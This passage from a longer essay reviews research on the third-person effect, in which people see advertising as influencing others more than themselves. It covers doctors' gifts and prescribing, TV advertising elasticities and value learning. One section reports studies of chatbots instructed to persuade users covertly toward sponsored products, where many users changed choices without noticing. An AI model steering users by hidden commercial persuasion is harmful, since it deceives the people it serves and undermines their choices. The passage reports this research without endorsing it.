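In 2008, Ye Sun and colleagues combined 372 of these results in a meta-analysis. The third-person effect was large for messages, such as pornography, that it seems bad to be influenced by (d = 0.86). It was slightly reversed for messages that it seems good to be influenced by (d = −0.17), though that reversal could have been due to chance.

Moser, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *The first-person effect. A reconsideration of two meta-analyses*, suspected that the second group of messages was too mixed. For example, a man who dislikes rap may say that a song against violence had no impact on him, even though he agrees with every word. The main purpose of all advertisements is to persuade, so questions about their influence have a clearer meaning. Moser and colleagues therefore reanalysed only the results on advertising. They also reanalysed the results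 on public service announcements from a second collection, which Martin Eisend published in 2017.

| Messages | Results | d | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undesirable to be moved by (such as commercial and political advertisements) | 27 | 0.83 | 0.72 to 0.94 |
| Unclear | 5 | 0.53 | 0.27 to 0.79 |
| Desirable to be moved by (mainly advertisements for social causes) | 7 | −0.47 | −0.70 to −0.24 |
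| Public service announcements, from Eisend's collection | 33 | −0.16 | −0.27 to −0.04 |

A d of 0.83 means that the average rating for others was 0.83 standard deviations above the average rating for oneself. For example, if people answered on a scale from 1 to 7 and the standard deviation was about 1.5 points, they might rate the effect on themselves at 3 on average and the effect on others at a little over 4. If the ratings followed a bell curve, about 80% of the ratings for others would be higher than the average self-rating. The figure measures only the gap, so it doesn't show whether people think advertising hardly affects anyone or affects everyone a good deal.

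The figure for public service announcements uses a different unit, the standard deviation of the gaps. If people who give themselves high ratings also tend to give others high ratings, the gaps can vary less than the ratings do, which makes d larger for the same average gap. We therefore can't tell from −0.47 and −0.16 alone how much smaller the second effect is.

Estimates of the first-person effect also depend on which studies one includes. Eisend's average for public service announcements was −0.09, which Moser and colleagues took as a sign that there is no general first-person effect. After a preliminary analysis, they read every study, dropped those they considered unsuitable and arrived at −0.16.

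Some of their reasons for excluding studies were good. In certain studies, for example, admitting that a message had influenced you also meant admitting that you had behaved badly before. But they kept a study of anti-smoking advertisements in which most participants didn't smoke, and it is hard to know what a non-smoker means when she rates how much such an advertisement affects her smoking. They expected to find a first-person effect, and the confidence interval ends at −0.04, close to zero, so a few different decisions about which studies to include might have removed the effect.

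The larger figure, −0.47, comes from only seven results with 736 participants in total. Moser and colleagues also left out two studies from Sun's collection and corrected three results that the original coders had entered with the wrong sign. The evidence for the third-person effect in commercial and political advertising is much stronger, because it includes 27 results and the effect is close to what Sun and colleagues found for undesirable messages of all kinds.

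### Who is mistaken

If a representative group of people think that advertising affects them less than it affects the average person, some of them must be wrong, because together they make up the average. But the gap between the two ratings alone doesn't show who is wrong or what their mistake is.

Imagine a town of four people, in which influence means the number of purchases out of every hundred that advertising changes. All four say "2 for me, and 5 for the average person here". The truth could be any of these:

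| | Ana | Ben | Carl | Dora | Average | Who is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising is weak | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | All four, about the average person |
| Advertising is stronger | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | All four, about themselves |
| Advertising works unevenly | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 5 | Ben, Carl and Dora, about themselves |

If advertising works unevenly, Ana is right about herself and about the town, although her gap is as large as everyone else's. In general,

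average gap = (average rating of others − true average) + (true average − average self-rating)

The true average cancels out, so a survey measures only the sum of the two errors. The errors could also cancel each other. If everybody in the town said "2 for me and 2 for the average person" when the truth was 5, there would be no gap, even though both ratings were too low.

Even this limited conclusion requires comparing people with others like them. In *Perceived offensiveness to the self, not that to others* (Zhang, 2023), 544 undergraduates in Hawaii, with an average age of 20, rated how much pornography would offend them and how much it would offend other Americans. They gave themselves 4.08 out of 7 and other Americans 4.63. They may be right, since most Americans are older than they are and may be more easily offended. Many psychology experiments also use student samples, so a gap between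 students' ratings of themselves and of "people in general" could be partly real.

It also matters whether researchers average people's ratings or count how many people say advertising affects them less than average. Most people can be right to say this if a few others are affected much more. Suppose advertising changes one in a hundred purchases for each of nine people and eleven in a hundred for a tenth person. The average is two in a hundred, so nine of the ten people are affected less than average.

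The rating scales are also a problem, because "4 out of 7" has no unit. A respondent might give the public a higher number because small effects on millions of people add up to a lot of sales, while believing that each person is no more gullible than she is. Asking how many purchases in a hundred are due to advertising would avoid this. But to find out which rating is wrong, researchers have to measure how much advertising changes what people do, as they have for doctors' prescriptions and brands' sales.

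### Why people see less influence on themselves

Many researchers explain the gap by self-enhancement, the wish to think well of oneself, because it is flattering to be harder to fool than other people. If so, the gap should reverse when being influenced is admirable, as when an advertisement asks parents to spend more time with their children. Moser, Soucek and colleagues (2025), in *The first-person effect*, call this prediction the reflection hypothesis, and the reversal in the earlier reanalysis supports it.

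People also seem to think advertising affects those close to them less than it affects the public. Meirick (2005), in *Rethinking the Target Corollary*, found this for friends and cigarette advertisements. But people know whether their friends smoke, so they may have been relying on that knowledge and not just being kind.

The reversal might also come from what people can remember. A man who fits a smoke alarm after seeing a public service announcement probably knows why he did it, because the announcement gave him a reason. An advertisement that only makes a brand of cola familiar gives him nothing to recall. He reaches for the brand he knows, and if someone asks why, he says he likes it.

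In their 1977 paper *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little direct access to the causes of their own choices. In one experiment, shoppers chose between four identical pairs of nylon stockings, and 40% chose the pair on the far right while only 12% chose the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked, almost everyone denied that it had influenced them. In another experiment, people memorised pairs of words and then named a detergent. Those who had learned the pair "ocean" and "moon" were about twice as likely to say "Tide", but they explained that Tide was the best-known brand or that they liked the box.

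People's poor access to the causes of their own behavior explains how they could miss an advertisement's effect on them, but it doesn't by itself explain why they think advertising affects others more. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people infer these causes from general beliefs about why anyone does things. If so, a woman who believes that advertising leads people to buy cola should conclude that it led her to buy some too.

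People may think advertising affects others more than themselves because of the bias blind spot, the tendency to see biases more readily in others than in oneself. In 2002, Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross found that Stanford students considered themselves less prone to a range of biases than the average American. In a related experiment, students who had rated themselves better than average read that most people do this, and most of them still said their own ratings were accurate or too modest.

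Pronin and Matthew Kugler later found that people judge their own bias mainly by looking inward and give less weight to how they behaved, but don't judge other people's bias this way. The blind spot persisted even when people could read what someone else had been thinking, so knowing their own thoughts better did not fully explain it. It disappeared after people learned how much of thinking is unconscious, and therefore how little looking inward can reveal.

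On this account, the woman with the cola searches her mind for a moment when an advertisement swayed her, finds none and concludes that it had no effect. When she looks at her neighbour, she sees the advertisement and the bottle and connects them. She may also define influence too narrowly, as being talked into something she had no good reason to want. That may never have happened to her, but advertising could still have made her aware of a product or tipped her towards one of several similar brands.

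Self-enhancement and reliance on introspection probably both contribute. Self-enhancement explains the reversal for admirable messages more simply than introspection does, since most people can't observe the causes of their good deeds any better than the causes of their purchases. But a dislike of looking gullible doesn't explain why teaching people about the unconscious should close the gap. If anything, it should make them resist the lesson.

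Which explanation is right also affects what someone can learn about people's preferences from their answers. If people claim more influence from messages they approve of, the ratings are a poor measure of advertising's effect on them but a rough guide to which influences they are willing to acknowledge. Even then, researchers decided which messages counted as desirable. For instance, they classed political advertisements as undesirable, although a party's supporters may be proud to have listened to one.

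### Showing people that an advertisement fooled them

Brad Sagarin, Robert Cialdini and colleagues tested whether people become harder to deceive once they stop thinking they are immune. The three experiments in their 2002 paper, *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability*, used advertisements that rely on authority. Some ads featured real experts on the product, and others featured people who only looked authoritative, such as a model dressed as a stockbroker.

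In the first experiment, students learned to tell deceptive advertisements from honest ones. They then found the deceptive ones less persuasive and the honest ones more persuasive, so the lesson had not simply made them cynical. This matters because Khon and colleagues found that people also detect persuasion where there is none. In the second experiment, the resistance extended to new advertisements and lasted beyond the laboratory session.

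The third experiment added a demonstration in which students first wrote down how convincing they found a deceptive advertisement. They then read that if they had found it even somewhat convincing, it had fooled them, and the researchers pointed out that its expert, a stockbroker, was fake. This produced more resistance than telling students that such advertisements could fool them. Students can agree with a general warning and still apply it only to other people, but a student who has just written that she found the advertisement convincing has evidence that she can be fooled.

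Some students may have marked later advertisements down to avoid being fooled again, and their ratings may not reflect what they would buy. The experiment still helps to show which judgements are errors. When students saw why the advertisement had convinced them, they became less willing to be convinced in that way, which suggests that their first reaction was a mistake by their own standards. They did not become less willing to be convinced by real experts.

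### Bots and AI-written messages

The gap also appears when people rate the influence of social bots, automated accounts that pose as people on social media. In *Exposure to social bots amplifies perceptual biases and regulation propensity* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2023), participants rated the bots' influence on themselves at 2.0 and on others at 3.1, on a scale from 1 to 5.

They then tried to pick out the bots among 20 profiles, without learning whether they were right. Afterwards they gave themselves 2.3 and others 3.5. Seeing how hard the task was made them feel more vulnerable, but it raised their estimate for others slightly more. The study had no comparison group that answered twice without seeing the profiles, so some of the change could come from repeating the questions.

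Yan and colleagues also compared participants' confidence in spotting bots with their accuracy. Participants who were more confident before the task did very slightly better, but confidence explained only about 1% of the differences in accuracy. Confidence measured after the task did not predict accuracy. People who feel sure that they can recognise a bot therefore have little basis for that confidence. However, someone can miss a bot and still ignore what it posts.

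Studies disagree about whether people think AI-written falsehoods affect them less than they affect others. Chen and Chiu (2026), in *Cognitive Load, Emotional Asymmetry, and the Third-Person Effect*, showed people health messages and measured the gap between the effect they expected on others and on themselves. The gap was wider among those who knew more about AI or were more confident in checking facts, and narrower when the messages took more mental effort to judge. The wider gap among people who knew more isn't necessarily an error, since they may really be harder to fool.

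Existing knowledge widened the gap, but short lessons narrowed it and also made people better at detecting false messages, particularly when the lessons dealt with emotional manipulation. Perhaps people who already know a lot about AI mainly notice other people's ignorance, while a lesson with examples shows learners how they could be fooled themselves, as Sagarin's demonstration did.

By contrast, the 726 respondents in *We Are Equally Vulnerable?* (Fu and Li, 2026) said that AI-generated misinformation easily influenced them too. People may be more willing to admit this about a new technology that has a reputation for fooling everybody. Their modesty doesn't prove they were accurate, for the same reason that a gap of zero didn't prove it in the four-person town.

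People still rate themselves favorably when the influence is welcome. Chung, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *I see a double-edged sword*, surveyed 1,004 Americans about ChatGPT and found that respondents expected to benefit from it more than others would. They also thought they were better able than others to use it critically. Both answers are flattering, as the self-enhancement explanation predicts.

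Davison's point that people act on their beliefs about others also holds when the influence comes from bots. The share of Yan's participants who favoured the strictest rules rose from 27% to 39% after the task. Participants who most raised their estimate of the bots' influence on others tended to move further towards strict rules, while changes in their estimate of the influence on themselves made no difference. Their beliefs explained only a few per cent of the variation.

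People who support rules for this reason want to limit the bots' influence, so their support should weaken if they learn that they have overestimated it. But in two surveys, Zhang found that people's support for censoring sexual, violent and alcohol-related content depended partly on how much they thought it harmed others and also on how much it offended them personally. Evidence about the content's effects on other viewers would not answer the objection that it is offensive.

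### Advertisements inside a conversation

Some people worry about their own vulnerability to advertising in chatbots. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) reports an April 2025 survey of 48 people, in which 65% called such advertisements unacceptable and 4% called them acceptable. One respondent particularly feared hidden advertisements because "we often fail to notice their existence". Respondents in this literature rarely include themselves among those at risk, as this one did, and normally see the risk as falling on others.

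The fear is reasonable, because in an experiment with 179 people reported in *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), 49% of those whose chatbot disclosed its advertising still noticed no advertisements. Many noticed that the chatbot had mentioned products but did not consider this advertising. When the chatbot did not disclose its advertising, people rated answers with advertisements as more credible and helpful than answers without them.

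*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured what people chose as well as what they noticed. In the study, 2,012 regular e-book readers used either a search engine or a chatbot to pick a book to keep from a real catalogue. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored.

| How participants found a book | Chose a sponsored book |
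|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade people to take them | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade people without their noticing | 40.7% |

Only 22.3% of people who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot said they had noticed any bias or steering. The researchers did not ask how it would affect others, so this is not a third-person effect, but people's answers can be checked against the measured effect, which the usual pair of questions does not allow. Compared with the neutral chatbot, persuasion moved at least 34 in 100 people to a sponsored book. Even if everyone who noticed the steering was among them, about 12 in 100 changed their choice without noticing. The true number is probably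 higher, but, as with the card trick, nobody can tell which people they were.

People do have some awareness of what influences them, however. In *First Impressions* (2026), a study of online shopping, participants could tell to a modest extent whether an AI summary or other customers' reviews had influenced their view of a product more. When they were wrong, they mostly underestimated the AI summary. They ranked it as more influential than the reviews in 15.6% of cases, but it actually was in 27% to 28%.

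Noticing an influence doesn't necessarily stop it. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), participants ranked stocks before and after reading an AI's argument. The AI's recommendation stayed the same, but some versions of the argument drew on the participant's personal information. Participants weren't told about the personalisation, yet they reported feeling more influenced by the personalised arguments, and they did move further towards the AI's ranking. Those who considered themselves more expert moved less, so in this case a claim to be harder to persuade was partly true.

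Salvi and colleagues also tested whether learning about the sponsorship changed people's choices. Participants could first keep their book or swap it for a dollar, and between 30% and 39% kept it, depending on the group. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let everyone choose again. The share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points in each group that had talked to a persuasive chatbot. In the group that had used the search engine, it fell by only about 1 point, which could be chance.

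About one in seven of the people who had preferred the book to a dollar no longer did, even though the book had not changed. Either they resented the chatbot's methods or they now doubted that the book suited them. The drop was just as large among people who had seen the "Sponsored" labels all along.

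## Doctors' prescriptions and brands' sales as checks on claimed immunity

To check whether advertising affects people as little as they believe, researchers need a record of what those people did. They have prescriptions for doctors and sales figures for shoppers.

Doctors are an interesting test because they train for years in weighing evidence and have good reason to want to judge independently. A 2010 US law also makes drug companies report nearly everything they give to doctors, including the price of lunches, so anyone can compare the gifts with the doctors' prescriptions.

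### What doctors say about themselves

Steinman, Shlipak and McPhee (2001), in *Of principles and pens*, surveyed residents (doctors in training) at the University of California, San Francisco. Of the 105 who replied, 61% said that contact with drug companies and their promotions did not influence what they prescribed. Only 16% thought other physicians were equally unaffected.

Those answers could all be true if promotion swayed only the 39% who didn't claim to be unaffected. But some residents did act against their own views on gifts. All 13 who considered it inappropriate to accept conference lunches had accepted them, and all 18 who considered it inappropriate to accept pens had accepted pens.

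The residents also judged gifts more by price than by educational value. Public Citizen's *Drug Industry Influence on Medical Residents* (2001) reports that 86% approved of a free dinner with a lecture, but only 15% approved of free luggage. They seem to have assumed that small gifts have little effect, and most of the gifts in later records are small.

Doctors elsewhere give similar answers. *Interaction and medical inducement between pharmaceutical representatives and physicians* reviews 15 studies, and in all of them doctors almost always believed that sales representatives could influence their colleagues but not them. Doctors admit to some influences more readily than others. In one of the studies, 77% of trainee eye doctors said they had changed what they prescribed because free samples were available, but only 36% because of what a representative told them.

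The gap was smaller among about 600 doctors in *What do Libyan doctors perceive as the benefits, ethical issues and influences*. Of these doctors, 38% thought promotion had a major influence on doctors in general, and 20% thought it had a major influence on themselves. Most thought promotion had little influence on anyone, so if they underestimated it, they did so for their colleagues as well as themselves.

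### Lunches and prescriptions

*The effects of pharmaceutical firm enticements on physician prescribing patterns* (Orlowski and Wateska, 1992) is an early comparison of doctors' claims with their behaviour. It covers two drugs whose makers had invited doctors on all-expenses-paid trips to symposiums at sunny resorts. The researchers interviewed ten of the doctors invited to each symposium, and most of those who went believed the trip would not change what they prescribed. Pharmacy records showed that average use of one drug then rose from 81 units to 272, and use of the other from 34 to 87. There was no comparable change in use at large hospitals across the country.

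The increases are large, but they concern only two drugs. The pharmacy records also covered everyone's use of the drugs, so they can't show whether a particular doctor who denied being influenced was wrong.

DeJong, Aguilar and colleagues (2016), in *Pharmaceutical industry-sponsored meals and physician prescribing patterns for medicare beneficiaries*, examined much smaller gifts and many more doctors. They compared the 2013 prescriptions of 279,669 physicians with records of the gifts companies had given them to promote four brand-name drugs. Meals made up 95% of these gifts and were worth less than $20 on average.

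Doctors who had received a single meal were more likely than doctors who had received none to choose the promoted drug over its rivals, though the drug was still a small share of their prescriptions. The table gives the difference as an odds ratio, where 1.18 means the odds of choosing the drug were 18% higher. The last column converts the ratio into a share of prescriptions, assuming that a doctor without the meal would have prescribed the drug at the average rate.

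| Promoted drug | Type | Average share of its type | Odds ratio with one meal | Implied share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosuvastatin | Statin, for cholesterol | 8.8% | 1.18 | 10.2% |
| Nebivolol | Beta-blocker | 3.3% | 1.70 | 5.5% |
| Olmesartan | Blood pressure drug | 1.6% | 1.52 | 2.4% |
| Desvenlafaxine | Antidepressant | 0.6% | 2.18 | 1.3% |

Even if the meals caused the whole difference, they would have changed only about one or two prescriptions in a hundred. A doctor who looked back over her week and concluded that lunch had made no difference would be right about nearly every patient. The company could still profit, because the patients whose prescriptions changed may take the drug for years.

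Many other researchers have found the same pattern. In *Are financial payments from the pharmaceutical industry associated with physician prescribing?* (2021), Mitchell, Trivedi and colleagues reviewed 36 studies containing 101 analyses. In 89 of the analyses, doctors who received money or gifts prescribed more of the company's drugs, and no study found only null results. According to I.M. Matters' *Pharma payments associated with increased prescribing, systematic review finds* (2020), 67% of American physicians received such payments or gifts between 2015 and 2017.

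### Separating the lunch from the doctor

DeJong and colleagues warned that the association they found doesn't establish cause. Sales representatives have good reason to buy meals for doctors who already prescribe a lot of their drug, or who have many patients who might need it, and those doctors would prescribe more of it even without the meals. Mitchell and colleagues judged 21 of the 36 studies they reviewed to be at serious risk of bias.

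*Association between industry payments and prescriptions of long-acting insulin* matched doctors who had received payments in 2016 with similar doctors who had not, 102,590 in all. In 2017 the paid doctors had about 58 more insulin claims each. But the change in claims since 2016 differed by only 2.4 per doctor between the groups, so nearly all of the gap had already existed in 2016.

The smaller figure may be too low, however. The companies made the payments during 2016, so the payments may already have affected that year's claims, and many of the doctors had probably been having lunch with representatives for years.

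Mitchell and colleagues thought two other patterns pointed to a real effect. Prescribing tended to rise after a payment, and doctors who received more also prescribed more. The second pattern is weak evidence because companies may spend more on doctors with more patients, as *Associations between pharmaceutical industry interactions with physicians and chronic nonmalignant pain management* notes about opioids. Timing is more informative. *Pharma Payments Might Influence MS Drug Prescriptions, Researchers Argue* (2025) describes a study in which American neurologists were 34% more likely to prescribe a company's drug if they had received a payment from it that year, but only 3% more likely if the payment came four years earlier. Differences in caseload don't easily explain this decline, because a neurologist with an unusually large number of multiple sclerosis patients probably still has many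 of them four years later.

Carey, Daly and Li (2024), in *Nothing for Something*, used timing more carefully. They followed more than 20,000 doctors who treat cancer and looked at what happened after a drug's maker gave a doctor a gift for the first time in at least a year. The gift was almost always a meal, and 90% of the gifts cost less than $35. The researchers compared these doctors with others who received nothing for that drug over the same months.

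Before the meal, spending on the drug moved similarly in both groups. In the month of the meal, it jumped among the doctors who attended. Over the following year it averaged about 4% higher, though the increase had faded after about ten months. The doctors' existing habits can't explain a jump in that month. Something other than the meal could still have contributed, for instance if some doctors arranged to see a representative because they had just met a patient who might need the drug, but that seems unlikely to account for the whole jump.

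Drug companies argue that these meetings teach doctors about new treatments. If the lessons were useful, patients should live longer, but Carey and colleagues found no improvement in survival. They could rule out a fall in one-year mortality of more than about 0.74 percentage points. After a payment, doctors began treating patients who were already less likely to die, which should have made survival look better. An earlier study by Carey, Ethan Lieber and Sarah Miller, covering drugs that patients take at home, had similar results. "We just don't find any evidence for it," Carey told Medical Xpress (2020) about the claim that the meetings are educational.

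### Doctors who are nearly immune

The four per cent figure is the average effect of starting to receive occasional gifts. In *No Free Lunch?*, Grennan, Myers and colleagues (2024) estimated the effect of having any relationship with a drug company. They studied cardiologists in 2011 and 2012, when Pfizer was promoting the statin Lipitor and AstraZeneca its rival, Crestor.

Some university hospitals had strict rules against gifts from drug companies. This gave sales representatives less reason to work in the surrounding area, so nearby doctors received fewer meals even though the rules did not apply to them. A doctor's distance from such a hospital has little to do with how much she likes Lipitor. After adjusting for many differences between the doctors' patients and local markets, Grennan and colleagues could therefore compare otherwise similar doctors with different chances of receiving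 meals.

A relationship involving meals raised the average doctor's prescribing of the promoted statin by an estimated 34%, about as much as cutting the patient's share of the price by $28. Relative to the usual differences between doctors, the effect was about twice as large for those near the top of the range and indistinguishable from zero for those near the bottom.

Some doctors who say that lunch doesn't affect them are therefore probably right. But companies seem to know which doctors these are, because Grennan and colleagues found that representatives concentrated on the doctors most likely to respond. A doctor who receives many invitations therefore has some reason to doubt her own immunity. Yet *Interactions between physicians and the pharmaceutical industry generally and sales representatives specifically*, a review of earlier research, reports a strong correlation between how many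 gifts doctors received and how firmly they believed that representatives did not influence them. This may be because doctors who feel immune accept more gifts, or because accepting gifts makes doctors need to feel immune.

It is harder to tell whether the meal or the conversation over it changes what doctors prescribe. Ian Larkin and his co-authors studied university hospitals that restricted sales visits, and found that the average promoted drug's market share fell by 8.7% from an initial 19.3%. Carnegie Mellon University reports that the most common restriction was a ban on meals and small gifts, and that representatives could still visit. This suggests that gifts themselves have some influence, though representatives may also have visited less often, or found fewer doctors willing to listen, once they couldn't bring food.

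An influenced doctor doesn't necessarily harm her patients. According to medical guidelines, too few people take statins, and Grennan and colleagues estimate that in this case the payments left patients better off, despite the higher cost of the branded drugs. A patient who got a statin she needed might still object on learning that a free lunch had influenced the prescription. Her objection is instrumental if she only fears that the next lunch will lead her doctor to prescribe something useless, as the cancer study suggests it might.

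### Television advertising and supermarket sales

Advertising seems to affect shoppers choosing toothpaste much less than free meals affect doctors' prescriptions. Economists measure the effect of advertising with the advertising elasticity, the percentage change in sales that follows a 1% change in advertising. Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman (2021), in *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability*, estimated it for 288 brands of packaged goods sold in American shops.

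It is hard to tell how much advertising raises sales, just as it is hard to tell how much buying doctors lunch changes what they prescribe. A chocolate firm, for example, advertises before Christmas, when people would buy more chocolates anyway. Shapiro and his co-authors allowed for such patterns, then used the remaining differences in advertising between places and weeks to estimate its effect. In one method, they compared shops on either side of a border between two television markets, where similar people live a few miles apart but see different advertisements.

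The median elasticity was about 0.014 and the average about 0.023, including effects that carried over into later weeks. For roughly two thirds of the brands, the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Older estimates were far larger. In *How Well Does Advertising Work?* (2011), Sethuraman, Tellis and Briesch combined the results of studies going back to 1960 and found an average long-run elasticity of 0.24. To see what this means for sales, imagine a brand that sells a million packs a year. If the elasticity stays the same at every level of advertising, then

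new sales = old sales × (new advertising ÷ old advertising)^elasticity

With an elasticity of 0.014, doubling the advertising multiplies sales by 2^0.014, or about 1.0098, which adds some 9,800 packs.

| Elasticity | Extra packs from 10% more advertising | Extra packs from twice as much |
|---|---|---|
| 0.014 (median of the 288 brands) | 1,300 | 9,800 |
| 0.023 (average of the 288 brands) | 2,200 | 16,100 |
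| 0.24 (average of older studies) | 23,100 | 181,000 |

Advertising may have become less powerful since the 1960s, and Sethuraman and his co-authors found lower elasticities in more recent data. Some earlier researchers may also have attributed Christmas sales to advertising. Publication bias probably explains part of the difference too, because researchers and journals prefer clear results, so a study that finds no effect is less likely to be published.

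Selective publication can greatly exaggerate an effect when studies are imprecise. Suppose the true elasticity is 0.014 and each study has a standard error (its typical margin of error) of 0.03. An estimate must then be at least 0.059 to be statistically significant. If journals publish only significant positive results, every published figure will be more than four times the true value, even if every researcher calculated correctly. Shapiro and his co-authors reduced this problem by reporting the results for all 288 brands together, including the many for which they found no clear effect.

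### Why small effects are hard to measure

Advertising may have had an effect even when the estimate is indistinguishable from zero. Lewis and Rao (2015) explain why it is difficult to tell in *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*. They analysed 25 large experiments in which companies showed online advertisements to some people and not to others.

In a typical case, a company might spend 14 cents per person on a campaign and keep half of each sale. To earn a 25% return, the advertisements must raise sales by 35 cents per person. The average person spends $7 with the company during the campaign, but most people spend nothing and a few spend hundreds, so the standard deviation is about $75. A campaign can therefore earn a 25% return while raising sales by less than one two-hundredth of a standard deviation. Even the tiny effect in Facebook's experiment on emotions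 was about four times as large by this measure.

To have an 80% chance of detecting those 35 cents, the company would need about 1.4 million people, half of whom saw no advertisements. Finding out whether the campaign earned 25% or only broke even would take about 36 million people, because that difference is only 7 cents per person, a fifth as much, and the number of people needed grows with the inverse square of the difference.

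Shapiro and his co-authors had years of sales data from thousands of shops, and they report that a lack of data does not explain their small estimates, so the typical effect seems to be small. They also calculated that, for more than 80% of the brands, the last dollar spent on advertising lost money. Companies could easily overspend for years if, as Lewis and Rao argue, they can hardly measure what their advertising earns.

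A shopper can judge only from her own purchases, while the company has far more data, so her feeling that advertisements don't affect her is weak evidence about whether they do.

### The next advertisement and all the earlier ones

Suppose a household buys 20 packs of the imaginary brand every year. If the brand doubled its advertising and affected every household equally, this one would buy about one extra pack every five years at the median elasticity. A member of the household who says that another advertisement won't make any difference is very nearly right.

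But this figure measures the effect of changing advertising from its present level, and captures little of the effect of past advertising. If she picks a famous cola over one she has never heard of, that is partly because its maker has spent money for decades to make it familiar, and she would still recognise the can if the company stopped advertising for a month.

Shapiro and his co-authors compared places and weeks with more advertising to those with less. This method could not detect much of the effect of a long-established reputation, because a brand that has been famous everywhere for fifty years is famous in all the places they compared. Their results don't show how much of a brand's sales depends on its reputation, or how much of that reputation came from advertising and how much from people liking the product.

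The research on doctors gives a better idea of how far the two can differ. One study in *Association between physicians’ interaction with pharmaceutical companies and their clinical practices* followed family doctors through visits from a sales representative. The first visit multiplied the odds of their preferring the promoted drug by 2.39 and the second by a further 1.51, but the third made no significant difference. A doctor who predicted after two visits that the next one wouldn't change her mind would have been right, but the earlier visits might already have changed it. The researchers admitted that companies may have chosen to visit doctors who were about to adopt the drug anyway, so the figures could be too high.

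Grennan and colleagues note that a long relationship may have more effect than one additional payment would suggest. The gap between 4% for the start of occasional gifts and 34% for a continuing relationship is consistent with this, though the two estimates come from different drugs and methods.

Someone who says "Advertising doesn't affect me" can therefore be right about how she will respond to future advertisements but wrong about whether past ones influenced her. Her claim is also a poor guide to how she would respond to a salesman who brought her lunch, because long experience of ignoring commercials teaches a shopper very little about how she would treat someone who had been kind to her.

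### Advertising that works through other people

Kevin Simler (2014), in *Ads Don't Work That Way*, argues that an advertisement often doesn't have to change what a person thinks of the product, contrary to what has been assumed so far. His example is an advertisement showing Corona beer on a beach. Simler thinks that people learn from it what bringing Corona to a party will convey to the other guests. Someone who wants to seem relaxed may then buy it, even if she likes it no better than before. On the usual theory, people instead come to associate Corona with relaxation and feel a vague warmth when they see it in a shop.

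This works only if the beer's image is common knowledge, meaning that everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on. A woman who had seen the advertisement alone in her kitchen would not know whether her friends would understand the message. Simler calls the process cultural imprinting.

He predicts from it that one advertisement in front of the Super Bowl's 100 million viewers should be worth more than advertisements on a hundred programmes with a million viewers each, because Super Bowl viewers know that everyone else is watching too. He also expects companies to build images for products that other people see, such as beer and shoes, rather than for unseen ones such as bed sheets, and to keep to one image for each brand. If advertisements only had to please each viewer separately, Corona could be advertised to tired fathers as a beach beer and to students as a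 party beer, but then nobody could be sure what bringing it would convey.

These observations are clever, but they aren't strong evidence. Simler says he doesn't know whether advertisers get more than proportional value from large audiences, and he later added that some companies do advertise bed sheets in just the way his theory implies they shouldn't. Bed sheets also differ from beer in that people buy them only once every few years, so a company has less to gain from being on their minds. The Super Bowl may be valuable simply because it is one of the few programmes whose commercials people pay attention to. A better test would compare the advertising elasticities of products used in public with those of similar products used at home.

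If Simler is right about even some products, a person can be correct that advertising has never changed her tastes and still buy different things because of it. She might drink whatever is cheapest at home but bring Corona to a barbecue. The effect may be strongest when she buys presents, because she knows less about what other people like and has to rely on what they are supposed to like. Even if she ignored advertisements and learned what brands mean by watching her friends, their choices would pass on the advertising's influence. She would also be responding to advertising if she avoided a brand because its advertisements had made it embarrassing.

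The advertisement can make Corona seem relaxed even if it persuades nobody. Suppose that every guest at the barbecue is privately unmoved by the beach, but each assumes, as people usually do, that advertising works on the others. They will all expect Corona to seem relaxed, and it will, even though they are wrong about one another's tastes.

Simler concludes that thinking critically about such advertisements doesn't protect us, because buying the product is a sensible response to what other people will think. He still believes that the advertisements manipulate us. This fits poorly with the definitions based on trickery or on bypassing reason, since the buyer may understand exactly what is going on. She could buy the beer and still object that a company, without asking anyone, had changed what other people infer from her choices.

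## Building these judgements into a model of what people want

Suppose a machine shops for someone who likes Corona but objects to how the company created the beer's image. The machine has to infer what she wants from what she does and says, a task computer scientists call value learning. It usually represents her wants as a utility function, a rule that assigns higher numbers to the things she prefers. Whether the model can represent her objection depends on what the function assigns numbers to.

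### End states and histories

Suppose the numbers are attached only to end states. Write h for a history, meaning everything that happens along the way, and e(h) for the state in which it ends. The value of a history is then

U(h) = u(e(h))

Natasha ends up out for the evening whether she chose to go (h₁) or obeyed an order (h₂). Since e(h₁) and e(h₂) are the same, U(h₁) must equal U(h₂). But if she prefers to have chosen, U(h₁) must be greater than U(h₂), and no function u can satisfy both conditions. Adding chance doesn't help, because if a person and a pair of dice give the same odds of every payoff, the average value of u is the same for both.

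This problem can arise even when nobody interferes. A woman watching a murder mystery will learn who the killer is by the end. If a friend told her in the first minute, she would know it just as well, but most viewers would be annoyed with the friend.

A function that gives a number to each whole history can represent these cases. It could give 10 to an evening out that Natasha chose, 7 to the same evening if she was ordered to go, and 4 to an evening at home that she chose. The numbers also measure how much the route matters to her. To avoid the order, she would accept a duller evening out worth more than 7, but she would rather obey the order than stay at home.

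Adding Natasha's memory of the order to the end state does not fix the simpler function. A machine could get a perfect score by ordering her out and making her forget, or by steering her so subtly that she never noticed. Members of Change My View, for example, did not know they had been deceived until the moderators told them. To rule this out, the end state would have to include an accurate record of what happened, so the function would in effect be scoring histories.

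However, a modeller who defines preferences over histories can fit any behaviour. For any person, the modeller can define a function that gives 1 to every history in which she does exactly what she would do in each situation, and 0 to all others. She maximises this function perfectly. Under such a function, even a man who buys a cola, pours it down the sink and buys another is doing exactly what he wants. Since such a function exists for every possible pattern of behaviour, we learn nothing about a person by finding one.

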